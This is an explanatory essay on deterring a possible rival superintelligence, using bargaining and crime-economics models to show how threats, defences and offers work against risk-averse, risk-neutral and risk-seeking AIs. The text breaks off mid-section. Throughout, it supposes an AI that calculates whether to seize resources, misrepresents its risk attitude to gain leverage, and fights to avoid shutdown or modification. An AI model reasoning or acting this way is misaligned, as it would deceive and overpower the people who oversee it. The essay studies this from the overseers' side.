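# Deterring a rival superintelligence whose risk attitude is unknown

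## Deterrence, risk attitude and private information

Deterrence means stopping another party from doing something by giving it reason to expect that it will end up worse off if it does. Strategists worked out much of the theory for nuclear-armed states, and economists reason about crime and punishment in a similar way. The theory also applies to a possible conflict with a superintelligence, an AI system vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The deterrer is the party trying to prevent an attack or seizure of power, the rival is the superintelligence, and the challenge is the attack or seizure itself. How large a threat the deterrer needs depends partly on the rival's risk attitude, which the deterrer may not know. The rival may avoid gambles, judge them by their average result, or seek them out.

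A deterrer can increase the losses a rival would suffer from a challenge or reduce the challenge's chance of success. Deterrence by punishment leaves the rival able to win but threatens it with losses, such as destroyed data centres or a permanent cut in its supply of chips. Deterrence by denial makes the challenge likely to fail, through hardened networks, close monitoring, or power grids that no single intrusion can capture. Offering the rival benefits also helps, because a rival that does well in peace has more to lose from a challenge.

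Expected utility puts these levers into one calculation. A utility is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and an agent that follows the theory picks the option with the highest expected utility. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modeled war as a costly lottery of this kind. If winning everything in dispute has utility 1 and losing it all has utility 0, war is worth p − c to the rival, where p is its probability of winning and c is the utility it loses by fighting. The rival stays peaceful as long as what it has in peace is worth at least p − c to it. Denial lowers p, punishment raises c, and an offer raises the value of peace.

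Fearon measures the cost of war, c, relative to the stakes, so a side with little to gain from victory has a high c even if it expects little physical damage. Two rivals that face the same retaliation can therefore have different values of c, and a deterrer cannot infer a rival's c from its own arsenal.

### An AI that makes the choice itself

The rival here is an AI system that itself decides whether to attack. The standard example in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, is an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which its developers never intended. If it pursues the goal openly, they will modify it or shut it down. Rebellion is its only hope of making many paperclips, and it loses little if the rebellion fails. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) treats AI and humanity as the two parties in a bargaining model of war. If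 a government owned the superintelligence and could reliably command it, the risk attitude of the government's leaders would matter instead of the AI's, and the older literature on states would apply almost unchanged.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models two ways humans can influence a rival superintelligence, by supplying resources such as labour and chips and by harming its interests. Neither requires explicit negotiation. But threats can backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game in which the human authorities either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. An AI that expects a shutdown has a stronger reason to fight, and humans who expect a fight have a stronger reason to attempt the shutdown. A threat therefore deters only if it is conditional,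 because an AI that expects to lose everything whether or not it attacks gains nothing by holding back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a better-known proposal, which aims to deter governments rather than a superintelligence. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence must expect other states to disable the project before it finishes. They would begin with espionage and covert tampering with training runs and, if these failed, move on to open cyberattacks and perhaps strikes on data centres. Most of this is deterrence by denial, since the sabotage makes the bid fail. Threats against assets unconnected with AI, the final step in the escalation, are deterrence by punishment. The superintelligence does not yet exist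 when these threats are made, so its own risk attitude does not affect whether they work.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control over an AI as a separate danger, which a standoff between states might postpone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the extra time as a benefit but raises the concern that states that deter one another through AI want systems that strongly favour their makers, which may make power-seeking systems more likely. The size of that effect is unclear, since states would train AI to serve their own interests even without a standoff.

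### Three attitudes to a gamble

Risk attitude is how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average payoff. Given a choice between $100 for certain and a coin flip for $200 or nothing, a risk-averse agent takes the $100, a risk-seeking agent takes the flip, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent.

The difference comes from the shape of the utility curve. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve flattens as it rises (it is concave), so $100 has more than half the utility of $200 and the agent prefers the sure sum. If each further dollar adds more, the curve steepens (it is convex) and the agent prefers the flip. If the curve is a straight line, the agent is indifferent.

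Suppose that the two sides contest a stock of computing capacity of size 1, and the rival holds half of it. The rival's utility for a share x is the square root of x if it is risk-averse, x if it is risk-neutral, and x squared if it is risk-seeking.

| Rival | Utility of a share x | Utility of the half it holds | Sure share worth as much as a fair coin flip for all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.71 | 0.25 |
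| Risk-neutral | x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 0.25 | 0.71 |

All three rivals assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting the whole stock, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them. They differ only in how they value the amounts in between. The risk-averse rival would accept a quarter of the stock instead of flipping, while the risk-seeking rival would refuse anything less than 0.71 of it.

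A risk-averse rival can still be dangerous. If it has an 80 per cent chance of taking everything at no cost, the gamble is worth 0.8 to it, more than the 0.71 it gets from its half, so it attacks. An observer can also mistake desperation for a taste for risk. If peace leaves the rival with nothing, its utility for peace is 0 whichever utility curve it has, and even a risk-averse rival will take any chance of winning that costs it nothing. A better peace would stop that rival, but the same improvement might do very little to deter a risk-seeking one that already holds a good share.

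### Why the attitude cannot be assumed

Much of the theory of war assumes a risk attitude for states. Fearon takes them to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, and his main result, that there is always some peaceful division both sides prefer to fighting, depends on this assumption. In his example, two people dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range. Risk aversion widens the range, and if both sides are risk-averse, it exists even when fighting is free.

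The result can fail when the risk-seeking rival from the example faces a risk-neutral deterrer and each is equally likely to win. If fighting has no cost, the rival will not accept less than 0.71 of the stock and the deterrer will not concede more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. A bargaining range exists only if fighting costs each side more than about 12 per cent of the value it sets on the whole stock.

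Fearon assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking because they normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a "compulsive gambler" who accepts a run of bets that will, on average, destroy the state and the regime. He allows that Hitler may have been such a leader. This argument is about the kind of people who come to run countries, so it gives little guidance about an AI whose preferences come from training. Forethought assumes that its paperclip-maker values paperclips linearly and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, so it also values resources linearly and is risk-neutral. With even odds of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

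An AI could also value resources more than linearly. For example, its goal might be a project that works only at enormous scale, so that half the resources would achieve far less than half the result. Its utility would then be convex in resources, making it risk-seeking even if it had no taste for gambling itself. Nobody knows how likely such goals are. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, which would be pointless if developers could already count on risk aversion.

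### Risk attitude needs a scale

Fearon notes in passing that risk attitude exists only relative to some underlying measure, such as money. Barry O'Neill argues this much more forcefully in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998). Calling an agent risk-averse requires knowing the average outcome of a gamble, and an average requires a scale on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Dollars are such a scale, since one more dollar bill takes $2 to $3 and $5 to $6, but IQ scores are not, because it is unclear in what sense a rise from 60 to 70 equals a rise from 130 to 140.

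Most decisions about wars and treaties involve a mixture of aims with no natural scale, and O'Neill concludes that talk of risk aversion in these cases is formally meaningless. Inventing a scale does not help. One early model of war, for example, spaced defeat, the status quo and victory equally. Splitting defeat into three grades changes the middle outcome and can reclassify the same leader from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

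Even a good scale may have competitors. O'Neill's investor puts $10,000 away for ten years at an annual interest rate i and spends the proceeds on a holiday. The investor's utility for the rate is i to the power 3/2, a convex curve, which means risk-seeking over interest rates. Now let the rate be 10 or 20 per cent with equal chances. The investor prefers this gamble to a sure 15 per cent. In money, the same gamble pays about $25,900 or $61,900, with an average of about $43,900, and the investor prefers that average for certain to the gamble. So the investor is risk-seeking in interest rates and risk-averse in money, with exactly the same preferences throughout. (O'Neill describes the money curve as concave without qualification. It is concave only at rates above about 5.9 per cent a year; below that the investor is risk-seeking on both scales. His point needs only the range where the two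 disagree.)

This objection can be partly answered for an AI that competes for resources. Computing capacity, energy and money come in units that add up, and O'Neill accepts Fearon's example of territory for the same reason. The deterrer also needs only to predict how the rival will choose among the gambles that the deterrer's threats and offers create, not to find the rival's one true risk attitude. If it measures these gambles in shares of computing capacity, it can describe the rival's attitude in the same units. Using another unit would change the label for that attitude but not the predictions. For instance, if computing capacity is measured by the square of the share, the risk-seeking rival becomes risk-neutral and the risk-neutral one becomes risk-averse, but each makes the same choices as before.

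Any such change leaves the order of the three rivals the same. O'Neill proposes a comparative definition that needs no outside scale. One agent is more risk-averse than another if its utilities, plotted on the vertical axis against the other's for the same outcomes, form a concave curve. So when the less averse agent prefers a sure outcome to a gamble, the more averse agent does too.

Other parts of the objection still hold. A rival may care about computing capacity, electricity and freedom from human modification, and there is no unit for measuring that freedom. Market prices can put a money value on some of these goods, but they apply to ordinary purchases, not to seizing everything on the market.

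O'Neill also defines risk attitude for bundles of goods. An agent chooses between two coin flips. One gives it both a car and a boat or nothing, and the other gives it either the car alone or the boat alone. Each item has a probability of one half under both options. An agent that prefers the first is risk-seeking, and one that prefers the second, which guarantees it something, is risk-averse. But O'Neill warns against inferring much from choices involving goods that are useless apart, like left and right shoes, and chips are nearly useless without electricity.

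An AI's attitude to resources also depends on how they convert into whatever it ultimately values, so a new technology that changes the conversion rate can change that attitude while the AI's goals stay fixed. Many copies of one AI may also run at the same time, and as Forethought points out, a copy might care about $5 paid to another copy as much as about its own $5, or not at all. How much a copy stands to lose from a failed attack depends on how much it cares about the other copies' resources.

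### Types, priors and private information

Game theorists use the term private information for facts that one party knows about itself and the other cannot observe. They model it by supposing that the party is one of several possible types, such as the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking rivals of the example. The rival knows its own type, but the deterrer can only assign a probability to each. The probabilities the deterrer holds before it sees the rival act are called its prior, and they may rest on poor evidence.

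The example simplifies by limiting the uncertainty to risk attitude. Goldstein expects information failures between humans and AI to be especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. A deterrer may therefore also be wrong about the odds of a successful challenge, and may mistake a merely confident rival for a risk-loving one.

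The deterrer can't rely on asking the rival about its risk attitude, because the rival may have reason to lie. Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain war between states, since they could in principle tell each other how strong or determined they are. They must also have an incentive to misrepresent these things. The risk-averse rival would accept a quarter of the stock to avoid an even gamble, but it will do better if the deterrer believes it is holding out for 0.71 of the stock. A rival that plans to attack instead benefits from seeming cautious, so that the deterrer spends less on defence.

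The deterrer therefore has to choose its threats and offers without knowing which of the three types it faces. This creates the risk-return tradeoff that Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell analysed, in which better terms for the deterrer make the rival more likely to fight. A threat just strong enough to stop the risk-averse rival from gambling its half does not deter the other two.

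## Calculating the threat that deters each kind of rival

How much stronger the threat must be for the risk-neutral and risk-seeking rivals follows from a single inequality. Suppose that a challenge can end in only two ways. If it succeeds, the rival takes the whole stock, which has utility 1. If it fails, the rival keeps whatever share the deterrer leaves it. Let q be the chance of failure, x the share the rival holds in peace, d the share it keeps after a failure, and u its utility curve. The rival holds back as long as

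u(x) ≥ (1 − q) + q × u(d)

The left side is the utility of the present share and the right side is the expected utility of a challenge. Solving for q gives the deterrence condition:

q ≥ (1 − u(x)) / (1 − u(d))

The top of the fraction is the utility that victory would add to what the rival already has, and the bottom is the gap in utility between victory and defeat. Denial raises q directly. Punishment lowers d, which widens the gap, so a smaller q is enough. An offer raises x. Deterrence depends on the rival's own estimates of these values, so a defence can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, though it may still defeat a challenge.

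If a rival holds half the stock and would lose everything in defeat, u(d) is 0 and the required q is 1 minus the utility of half the stock. The risk-averse rival holds back if it sees a 29 per cent chance of failure, the risk-neutral rival needs 50 per cent, and the risk-seeking rival needs 75 per cent. Milder punishments raise all three figures.

| Share the rival keeps after a failed challenge | Risk-averse: lowest q that deters | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
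|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no punishment) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If a rival loses nothing by failing, only certain failure deters any of the three kinds. Risk attitude matters once the rival has something to lose. Suppose the deterrer has threatened to leave a defeated rival only a quarter of the stock, and now threatens to leave it nothing. The probability of failure, q, needed to deter a challenge falls by 0.29 for the risk-averse rival, 0.17 for the risk-neutral one, and only 0.05 for the risk-seeking one.

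This happens because the two rivals' utility curves are steep in different places. The risk-averse rival's curve is steepest near zero. It gets a utility of 0.5 from a quarter of the stock, so losing its last quarter is as bad for it as falling from the whole stock to a quarter. The risk-seeking rival gets a utility of only about 0.06 from a quarter, so losing it hardly matters compared with the chance of getting everything.

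Harsher punishment does a great deal to deter a risk-averse rival but very little to deter a risk-seeking one. Threatening to take half of a risk-seeking rival's holdings lowers the required q, the probability that the defences stop a challenge, from 1 to 0.80. Threatening to take everything lowers it only to 0.75, so no threat against the rival's holdings will deter it if the defences stop less than 75 per cent of challenges. If they stop 60 per cent, for example, a threat to leave a quarter of the holdings deters only the risk-averse rival, and only just, while a threat to take everything also deters the risk-neutral rival.

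### Becker on certainty and severity

Economists know this tradeoff from the study of crime. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The offence brings an income Y. With probability p the courts convict the offender, who then suffers a punishment worth f in money. The expected utility of the offence is therefore

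p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Becker compares a rise in the probability of conviction, p, with an equal percentage rise in the punishment, f. For a risk-seeking offender, the rise in p lowers the expected utility of the offence more, and so prevents more offences. The rise in f has the greater effect on a risk-averse offender, and the two have the same effect on a risk-neutral one.

A small percentage rise in p lowers the offender's expected utility by an amount proportional to p × (U(Y) − U(Y − f)). The same percentage rise in f lowers it by an amount proportional to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the slope of the utility curve. Divided by p × f, the first amount is the average slope of the curve from Y − f to Y, and the second is the slope at Y − f. If the curve steepens as it rises, the average slope is larger, so raising certainty deters more. If the curve flattens, the slope at Y −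 f is larger, so raising severity deters more.

*Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2016) gives a numerical example. An offender faces a 50 per cent chance of a $500 fine. The authorities can raise the chance to 60 per cent or the fine to $600, and either change raises the average fine to $300. But the larger fine spreads the outcomes more widely, so a risk-averse offender dislikes it more than the higher chance, and a risk-seeking offender dislikes it less.

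Catching and convicting people costs money, while a heavier fine costs little. Becker therefore concludes that if offenders were risk-neutral or risk-averse, society would do best to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment until it had the desired effect. A deterrer facing a superintelligence can't do this, because Becker's punishment can grow without limit but a rival can lose no more than it has. With half the stock at stake, deterring even the risk-averse rival takes a 29 per cent chance of failure. Becker also asks how many offences society should put up with, given what it costs to prevent them, but a deterrer can't treat a successful seizure of everything as a tolerable loss.

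There is another difference, and it changes the result itself. Becker's offender keeps the income Y even if convicted, but a rival whose challenge fails does not get the prize. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, worked out what follows when the authorities take back some fraction a of the gain b from an offender they catch. With a fine of s, the expected payoff of the crime is

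b − p × a × b − p × s

Raising s increases only the last term, while raising p both increases the expected fine and reduces the expected gain. So whenever a is above zero, even risk-neutral offenders and some mildly risk-averse ones respond more to certainty than to severity.

They reach the same conclusion for crimes that fail in the attempt, provided that the measures that make punishment more likely also make success less likely, as when more police on the street catch more robbers in the act. This condition holds automatically for the rival in the example, because a failed challenge both denies it the prize and exposes it to punishment.

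The effect is large. Suppose each rival holds half the stock and expects to keep a quarter of the whole after a failure, so that the punishment takes 0.25. A 1 per cent rise in the chance of failure then lowers the expected utility of a challenge more than a 1 per cent rise in the punishment does, by a factor of 2 for the risk-averse rival, 3 for the risk-neutral rival and 7.5 for the risk-seeking one. For the risk-averse rival, severity has the larger effect only when the punishment already takes more than about 0.41 of its 0.50. The ranking of the three rivals is the one Becker's reasoning would suggest, but the line between "responds more to certainty" and "responds more to severity" no longer falls at risk neutrality. (Moving from a quarter to nothing still does much against the risk-averse rival, because that step doubles the punishment.)

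### What offenders' behaviour shows about their attitude to risk

The belief that certainty of punishment deters better than severity is much older than Becker's proof. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued for it in 1764, and Becker reports that people with judicial experience held it in his own day. If the belief is right, Becker's result implies that offenders seek risk, at least in the range of punishments they face. Becker also cites early estimates for seven American felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment.

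Many economists disliked the conclusion that criminals seek risk, since it makes them unlike everyone else, who mostly avoid risk in decisions about money. In 1997 William Neilson and Harold Winter offered another explanation, which Mungan and Klick summarise. Conviction may bring a harm, such as stigma, that does not depend on the size of the sentence. Doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected stigma, while doubling the sentence leaves it unchanged. A risk-averse offender can therefore respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the sentence.

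Michael Block and Robert Lind had offered another explanation in 1975. People discount the future, so the later years of a long sentence weigh less than the early ones, and an offender who is risk-averse about money can look risk-seeking about prison. Mungan and Klick illustrate the effect of discounting with a risk-neutral thief who has buried $100 and would have to wait until the end of any prison term to spend it. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a 25 per cent chance of a 25-year term, the loot is worth $77.31 to the thief on average. Doubling the chance of prison cuts that by 29 per cent, to $54.62, while doubling the term to 50 years cuts it by only 3 per cent, to $75.21.

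The evidence that certainty of punishment deters more than severity is weaker than the belief's popularity suggests. The most cited study, by Jeffrey Grogger in 1991, used Californian arrest records. Grogger measured certainty by the share of a person's past arrests that led to conviction, and severity by the average prison sentence the person had served. Certainty had a clear negative association with later arrests, while the estimate for severity was small and not statistically significant. Mungan and Klick object that people may not judge their chances of conviction from their own record alone, that nothing in the data resembles random assignment, and that an estimate may be insignificant because it is imprecise, not because the effect is small. Grogger also compared the effect of one unit of probability with the effect of one month of prison, although Becker's result concerns equal percentage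 changes.

They rate an experiment by Block and Vernon Gerety (1995) more highly. Students at the University of Arizona and inmates of an Arizona state prison bid for contracts and could collude to raise their profits. The experimenters varied the chance and size of the penalty for collusion. Students responded more to the size and prisoners more to the chance. The prisoners even seemed to collude more as the penalty grew, which suggests real risk-seeking. Yet both groups gave risk-averse answers to hypothetical survey questions, and presumably none of the prisoners was in prison for rigging bids.

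Other results are mixed. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that crime responds up to ten times as strongly to the chance of arrest as to the expected length of the sentence. But Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote found that when San Francisco and Israel raised their fines for running red lights, drivers with criminal records cut back as much as drivers without them. Joanna Shepherd found more crime where sentencing guidelines had made sentences more predictable. She reads this as a sign of risk aversion, since a risk-averse offender would fear a predictable sentence less than a variable one with the same average.

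These complications make a stronger response to certainty than to severity poor evidence that offenders seek risk, though they don't show that offenders avoid it. The same caution applies to an AI, because most of the complications have a counterpart there. Defeat may bring a fixed cost, such as modification or shutdown, whatever else the deterrer does. An AI that discounts the future would find a permanent cut in its chip supply little worse than a cut lasting decades. A failed seizure also always forfeits the prize. A rival that responds to better defences and ignores bigger threats could therefore be risk-neutral, or even moderately risk-averse.

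### The smallest share each rival will accept

The deterrer can also hold the chance of failure fixed and calculate the smallest share x that it must leave the rival under peace. This is the rival's reservation share, the x at which the two sides of the deterrence condition are equal. It is the certainty equivalent of the challenge, meaning the sure share that the rival values as much as the gamble.

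Suppose a challenge has a 0.4 chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves the rival with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.4 for all three rivals, so each will accept a guaranteed share of the stock if that share's utility is at least 0.4. The smallest such share is 0.16 for the risk-averse rival, whose utility is √x, 0.40 for the risk-neutral rival, and about 0.63 for the risk-seeking rival, whose utility is x². The risk-seeking rival therefore needs almost four times as much as the risk-averse one.

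| Chance that the challenge succeeds | Risk-averse: reservation share | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Better defences reduce the share each rival must be offered to keep the peace. Halving an attack's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the reservation share to a quarter of its former size for the risk-averse rival, to half for the risk-neutral rival, and to 71 per cent for the risk-seeking rival.

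Sparing a defeated rival also raises its reservation share, by an amount that depends on its risk attitude. If failure leaves the rival a tenth of the stock instead of nothing, and the chance of success is still 0.4, the reservation share rises to 0.35 for the risk-averse rival, 0.46 for the risk-neutral one and 0.64 for the risk-seeking one. The risk-averse rival's share more than doubles, while the risk-seeking rival's barely changes. A deterrer with some reason to spare a defeated opponent, perhaps because it cares about the welfare of AI systems, therefore gives up little by doing so against a risk-seeking rival and a lot against a risk-averse one.

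A deterrer that knew the reservation share exactly could offer that much and keep the rest. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser makes the corresponding point about a state that demands concessions under threat of war, and uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 to show how hard the number is to find. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators tried to discover how much Finland would yield before it chose to fight, at one point going over a map and asking whether the Finns would give up a particular island. The Finns understood why they were asking and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland ceded more than Stalin had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. Had either side known the other's limit and the likely course of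 the war, there was probably a bargain that both would have preferred.

### When no division satisfies both sides

Finland and the Soviet Union may have missed a bargain that existed, but with a risk-seeking rival there may be no bargain at all, as in the earlier case of even odds and fighting that does no damage. The gap is slightly wider when the rival's chance of success is 0.4. A risk-neutral deterrer will concede a share of at most 0.4, which more than satisfies a risk-averse rival and just satisfies a risk-neutral one, but a risk-seeking rival insists on 0.63.

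Costs of fighting can bring the bargaining range back. Fearon's result covers only sides that are not risk-seeking. A lecture on the mathematics of conflict, *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, goes further. It gives the two sides winning chances of 0.4 and 0.6 and has war cost each of them 0.2 in utility. Each side's utility for its own share is that share raised to a power, as with the three rivals. The lecture's four cases lead to these ranges for the share that goes to the weaker side:

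| Power in both sides' utility curves | Shares for the weaker side that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (risk-averse) | 0.04 to 0.84 |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 3/2 (mildly risk-seeking) | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| 2 (strongly risk-seeking) | none |

The bargaining range narrows steadily as both sides become more risk-seeking, but it still exists when both are mildly risk-seeking. Fearon's assumption that neither side is risk-seeking is therefore sufficient for a bargain but not necessary.

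The deterrer's own risk attitude matters as much as the rival's. With the same costs, a risk-seeking rival (power 2) and a risk-neutral deterrer can agree on any share for the rival from 0.45 to 0.60 of the stock. If fighting has no costs but the deterrer is as risk-averse as the risk-averse rival, it will concede up to 0.64 to avoid a war that it would probably win. The risk-seeking rival demands 0.63, so peace is possible, but it gives nearly two thirds of the stock to the weaker party. A rival that knows or guesses that the deterrer is risk-averse can exploit this.

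If the range is empty, better diplomacy won't help, because the problem is the odds and costs of fighting. At a 0.4 chance of success, as at even odds, the risk-neutral deterrer and the risk-seeking rival can agree only if fighting costs each of them more than about 12 per cent of the stock's value. Alternatively, the deterrer can strengthen its defences until the rival's chance of success no longer tempts it. But if fighting costs nothing, the rival wants more than the deterrer will concede at any odds short of certainty. At a 0.2 chance, for example, the rival wants 0.45 and the deterrer will concede only 0.2. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, under which a rival holding half the stock stays peaceful once challenges fail 75 per cent of the time. With defences that good the rival is content with its half, but a risk-neutral deterrer would do better on average by starting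 a war. When the range is empty, at least one side prefers to fight at every division, and that side need not be the rival.

### Doubt about the threat and about the reward

The calculations so far assume the rival is certain that the deterrer would carry out the punishment and that the rival would keep its share if it held back. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Sechser quotes, included both conditions in his account of coercion, in which the adversary must be better off doing what the coercer wants and worse off refusing.

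The deterrer might not punish a failed challenge, because the punishment would also destroy data centres that it relies on. If the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance of punishment, and otherwise expects to keep its half after failing, a higher chance of failure is needed to deter it. The required chance rises from 0.29 to 0.45 for the risk-averse rival, from 0.50 to 0.67 for the risk-neutral one, and from 0.75 to 0.86 for the risk-seeking one.

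Suppose the rival fully believes the threat but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the deterrer will take everything from it even if it stays peaceful. Peace is then also a gamble, with 0.8 times the utility of a guaranteed half, so the condition becomes q ≥ 1 − 0.8 × u(0.5).

| What the rival believes | Risk-averse: lowest q that deters | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment and reward are both certain | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
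| Punishment has a 50 per cent chance | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Reward has an 80 per cent chance | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Both doubts together | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Deterring a risk-averse rival that has both doubts takes almost as much denial as deterring a risk-seeking rival that trusts the deterrer completely. A risk-averse rival is easier to deter in large part because it values a safe half highly, and the deterrer loses that advantage if the half isn't safe. Doubt about the reward raises the threshold most for the risk-averse rival (by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the risk-seeking one), because that rival expected the most utility from peace.

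Reducing the rival's doubt about punishment can also increase its doubt about peace. A deterrer that tries to make its threats believable, for instance by preparing to shut the rival down at short notice, may give the rival more reason to fear an unprovoked shutdown. In the example, removing all doubt about punishment lowers the threshold for the risk-averse rival by 0.16. But if the preparations also cut the rival's trust in peace from certainty to 70 per cent, the threshold ends at 0.51, which is worse for the deterrer than the original 0.45.

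### Where punishment runs out

In the lowest row of the table of punishments, defeat means losing everything. The deterrer has no harsher threat of that kind, because it can't take more computing capacity than the rival has. Writers on law enforcement call offenders in this position judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the fine. Mungan and Klick give the example of a person with $10,000 in assets. Doubling that person's fine from $10,000 to $20,000 should change nothing, while doubling the chance of paying it may change a lot. They see a parallel in age, since a 40-year sentence may be no worse than a 20-year one for a 60-year-old.

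Threats do little to deter a rival that has little to lose. If the rival holds a tenth of the stock of resources and would lose all of it in defeat, challenges must fail 68 per cent of the time to deter a risk-averse rival, 90 per cent to deter a risk-neutral one and 99 per cent to deter a risk-seeking one. A deterrer that confines an AI to a small share of resources must therefore rely almost entirely on its defences.

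The same problem arises if the deterrer threatens its heaviest punishment for a minor offence. If it threatens to shut the rival down completely for a minor probe of its networks, a rival that has already made the probe and expects to be discovered has nothing more to lose by attempting a full seizure. The deterrer therefore needs to threaten a lighter punishment for the probe than for the seizure.

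Raising the rival's peaceful share from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance of failure needed to deter it by 0.07 if it is risk-averse, 0.10 if it is risk-neutral and 0.11 if it is risk-seeking. The reduction is largest for the risk-seeking rival, which responds least to punishment. But extra computing capacity may also make the rival stronger. If the additional tenth raises its chance of success by more than the reduction for its type, the offer makes an attack more likely. Offers that the rival values and can't easily turn into an attack, such as a guarantee against modification, avoid this problem if the rival believes them.

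Another way to deter a rival is to make victory worth less. Suppose a successful seizure would destroy a fifth of the stock, say because some chips are built to stop working when taken by force, leaving the victor with only 0.8 of it. If failure means total loss, the chance of failure needed to deter an attack drops from 0.29 to 0.21 for the risk-averse rival, from 0.50 to 0.38 for the risk-neutral rival and from 0.75 to 0.61 for the risk-seeking one. For the risk-seeking rival, this drop is nearly three times as large as the one from taking its last quarter of the stock in defeat, because it loses far more utility from a loss at the top of the scale than from an equal loss at the bottom. The deterrer would have to arrange the destruction in advance, though, since it may have no means of carrying out a threat after a successful seizure.

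## Inferring a rival's risk attitude from its choices

Deterring each of the three rivals takes a very different threat, so a deterrer will want to know which one it faces. The obvious evidence is the rival's behaviour. Suppose a rival that holds half the stock attacks, even though it has only a 0.4 chance of success and would lose everything if it failed. Those odds would deter the risk-averse and risk-neutral rivals but not the risk-seeking one, so the attacker seems to be risk-seeking.

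That inference assumes that the rival and the deterrer agree about the odds and about what peace is worth. A risk-neutral rival will also attack if it thinks its chance is above 0.5. Or it may accept the figure of 0.4 but see only a 0.7 chance that the deterrer will let it keep its half. Peace is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to it, and the attack is worth 0.4. By the deterrence condition, a rival that expects to lose everything in defeat attacks when

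p > t × u(0.5)

where p is its own estimate of its chance of success and t is the probability it gives to keeping its half in peace. The deterrer learns only that the left side was larger than the right. It does not see p, t or the shape of u, and each of the three rivals attacks under some combination of beliefs.

| Rival | If it trusts the peace fully, it attacks when it puts its chance above | If it puts its chance at 0.4, it attacks when its trust in the peace is below |
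|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.25 | any level |

A risk-neutral rival would also attack at a 0.4 chance of winning if it expected to keep more than a sixth of the stock after a failure, or if it expected victory to let it expand the stock by more than a quarter. Restraint is just as hard to interpret. A rival that holds back may be risk-seeking and put its chance of winning below 0.25, or it may be waiting for better odds.

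An attack is still some evidence of the rival's risk attitude. Suppose the deterrer's prior is 0.1 that the rival is risk-seeking, 0.6 that it is risk-neutral and 0.3 that it is risk-averse. The deterrer is sure that a risk-seeking rival would attack in this position, and thinks that 20 per cent of risk-neutral rivals and 10 per cent of risk-averse ones would hold beliefs that lead them to attack. After an attack, the probability that the rival is risk-seeking rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but it is more likely to be risk-neutral, at 0.48. If the deterrer halves its estimates of how often the other two types hold such beliefs, the probability that the rival is risk-seeking after an attack becomes 0.57. The result therefore depends on a guess about the rival's beliefs, which the attack does not test.

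### Why more of the same evidence does not help

Econometricians call it an identification problem when two explanations predict exactly the same data, so that more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. The best-known case for risk attitude is the first-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. A bidder profits if it wins with a bid below its valuation, but a lower bid is less likely to win. Risk-averse bidders accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, so they bid closer to their valuations.

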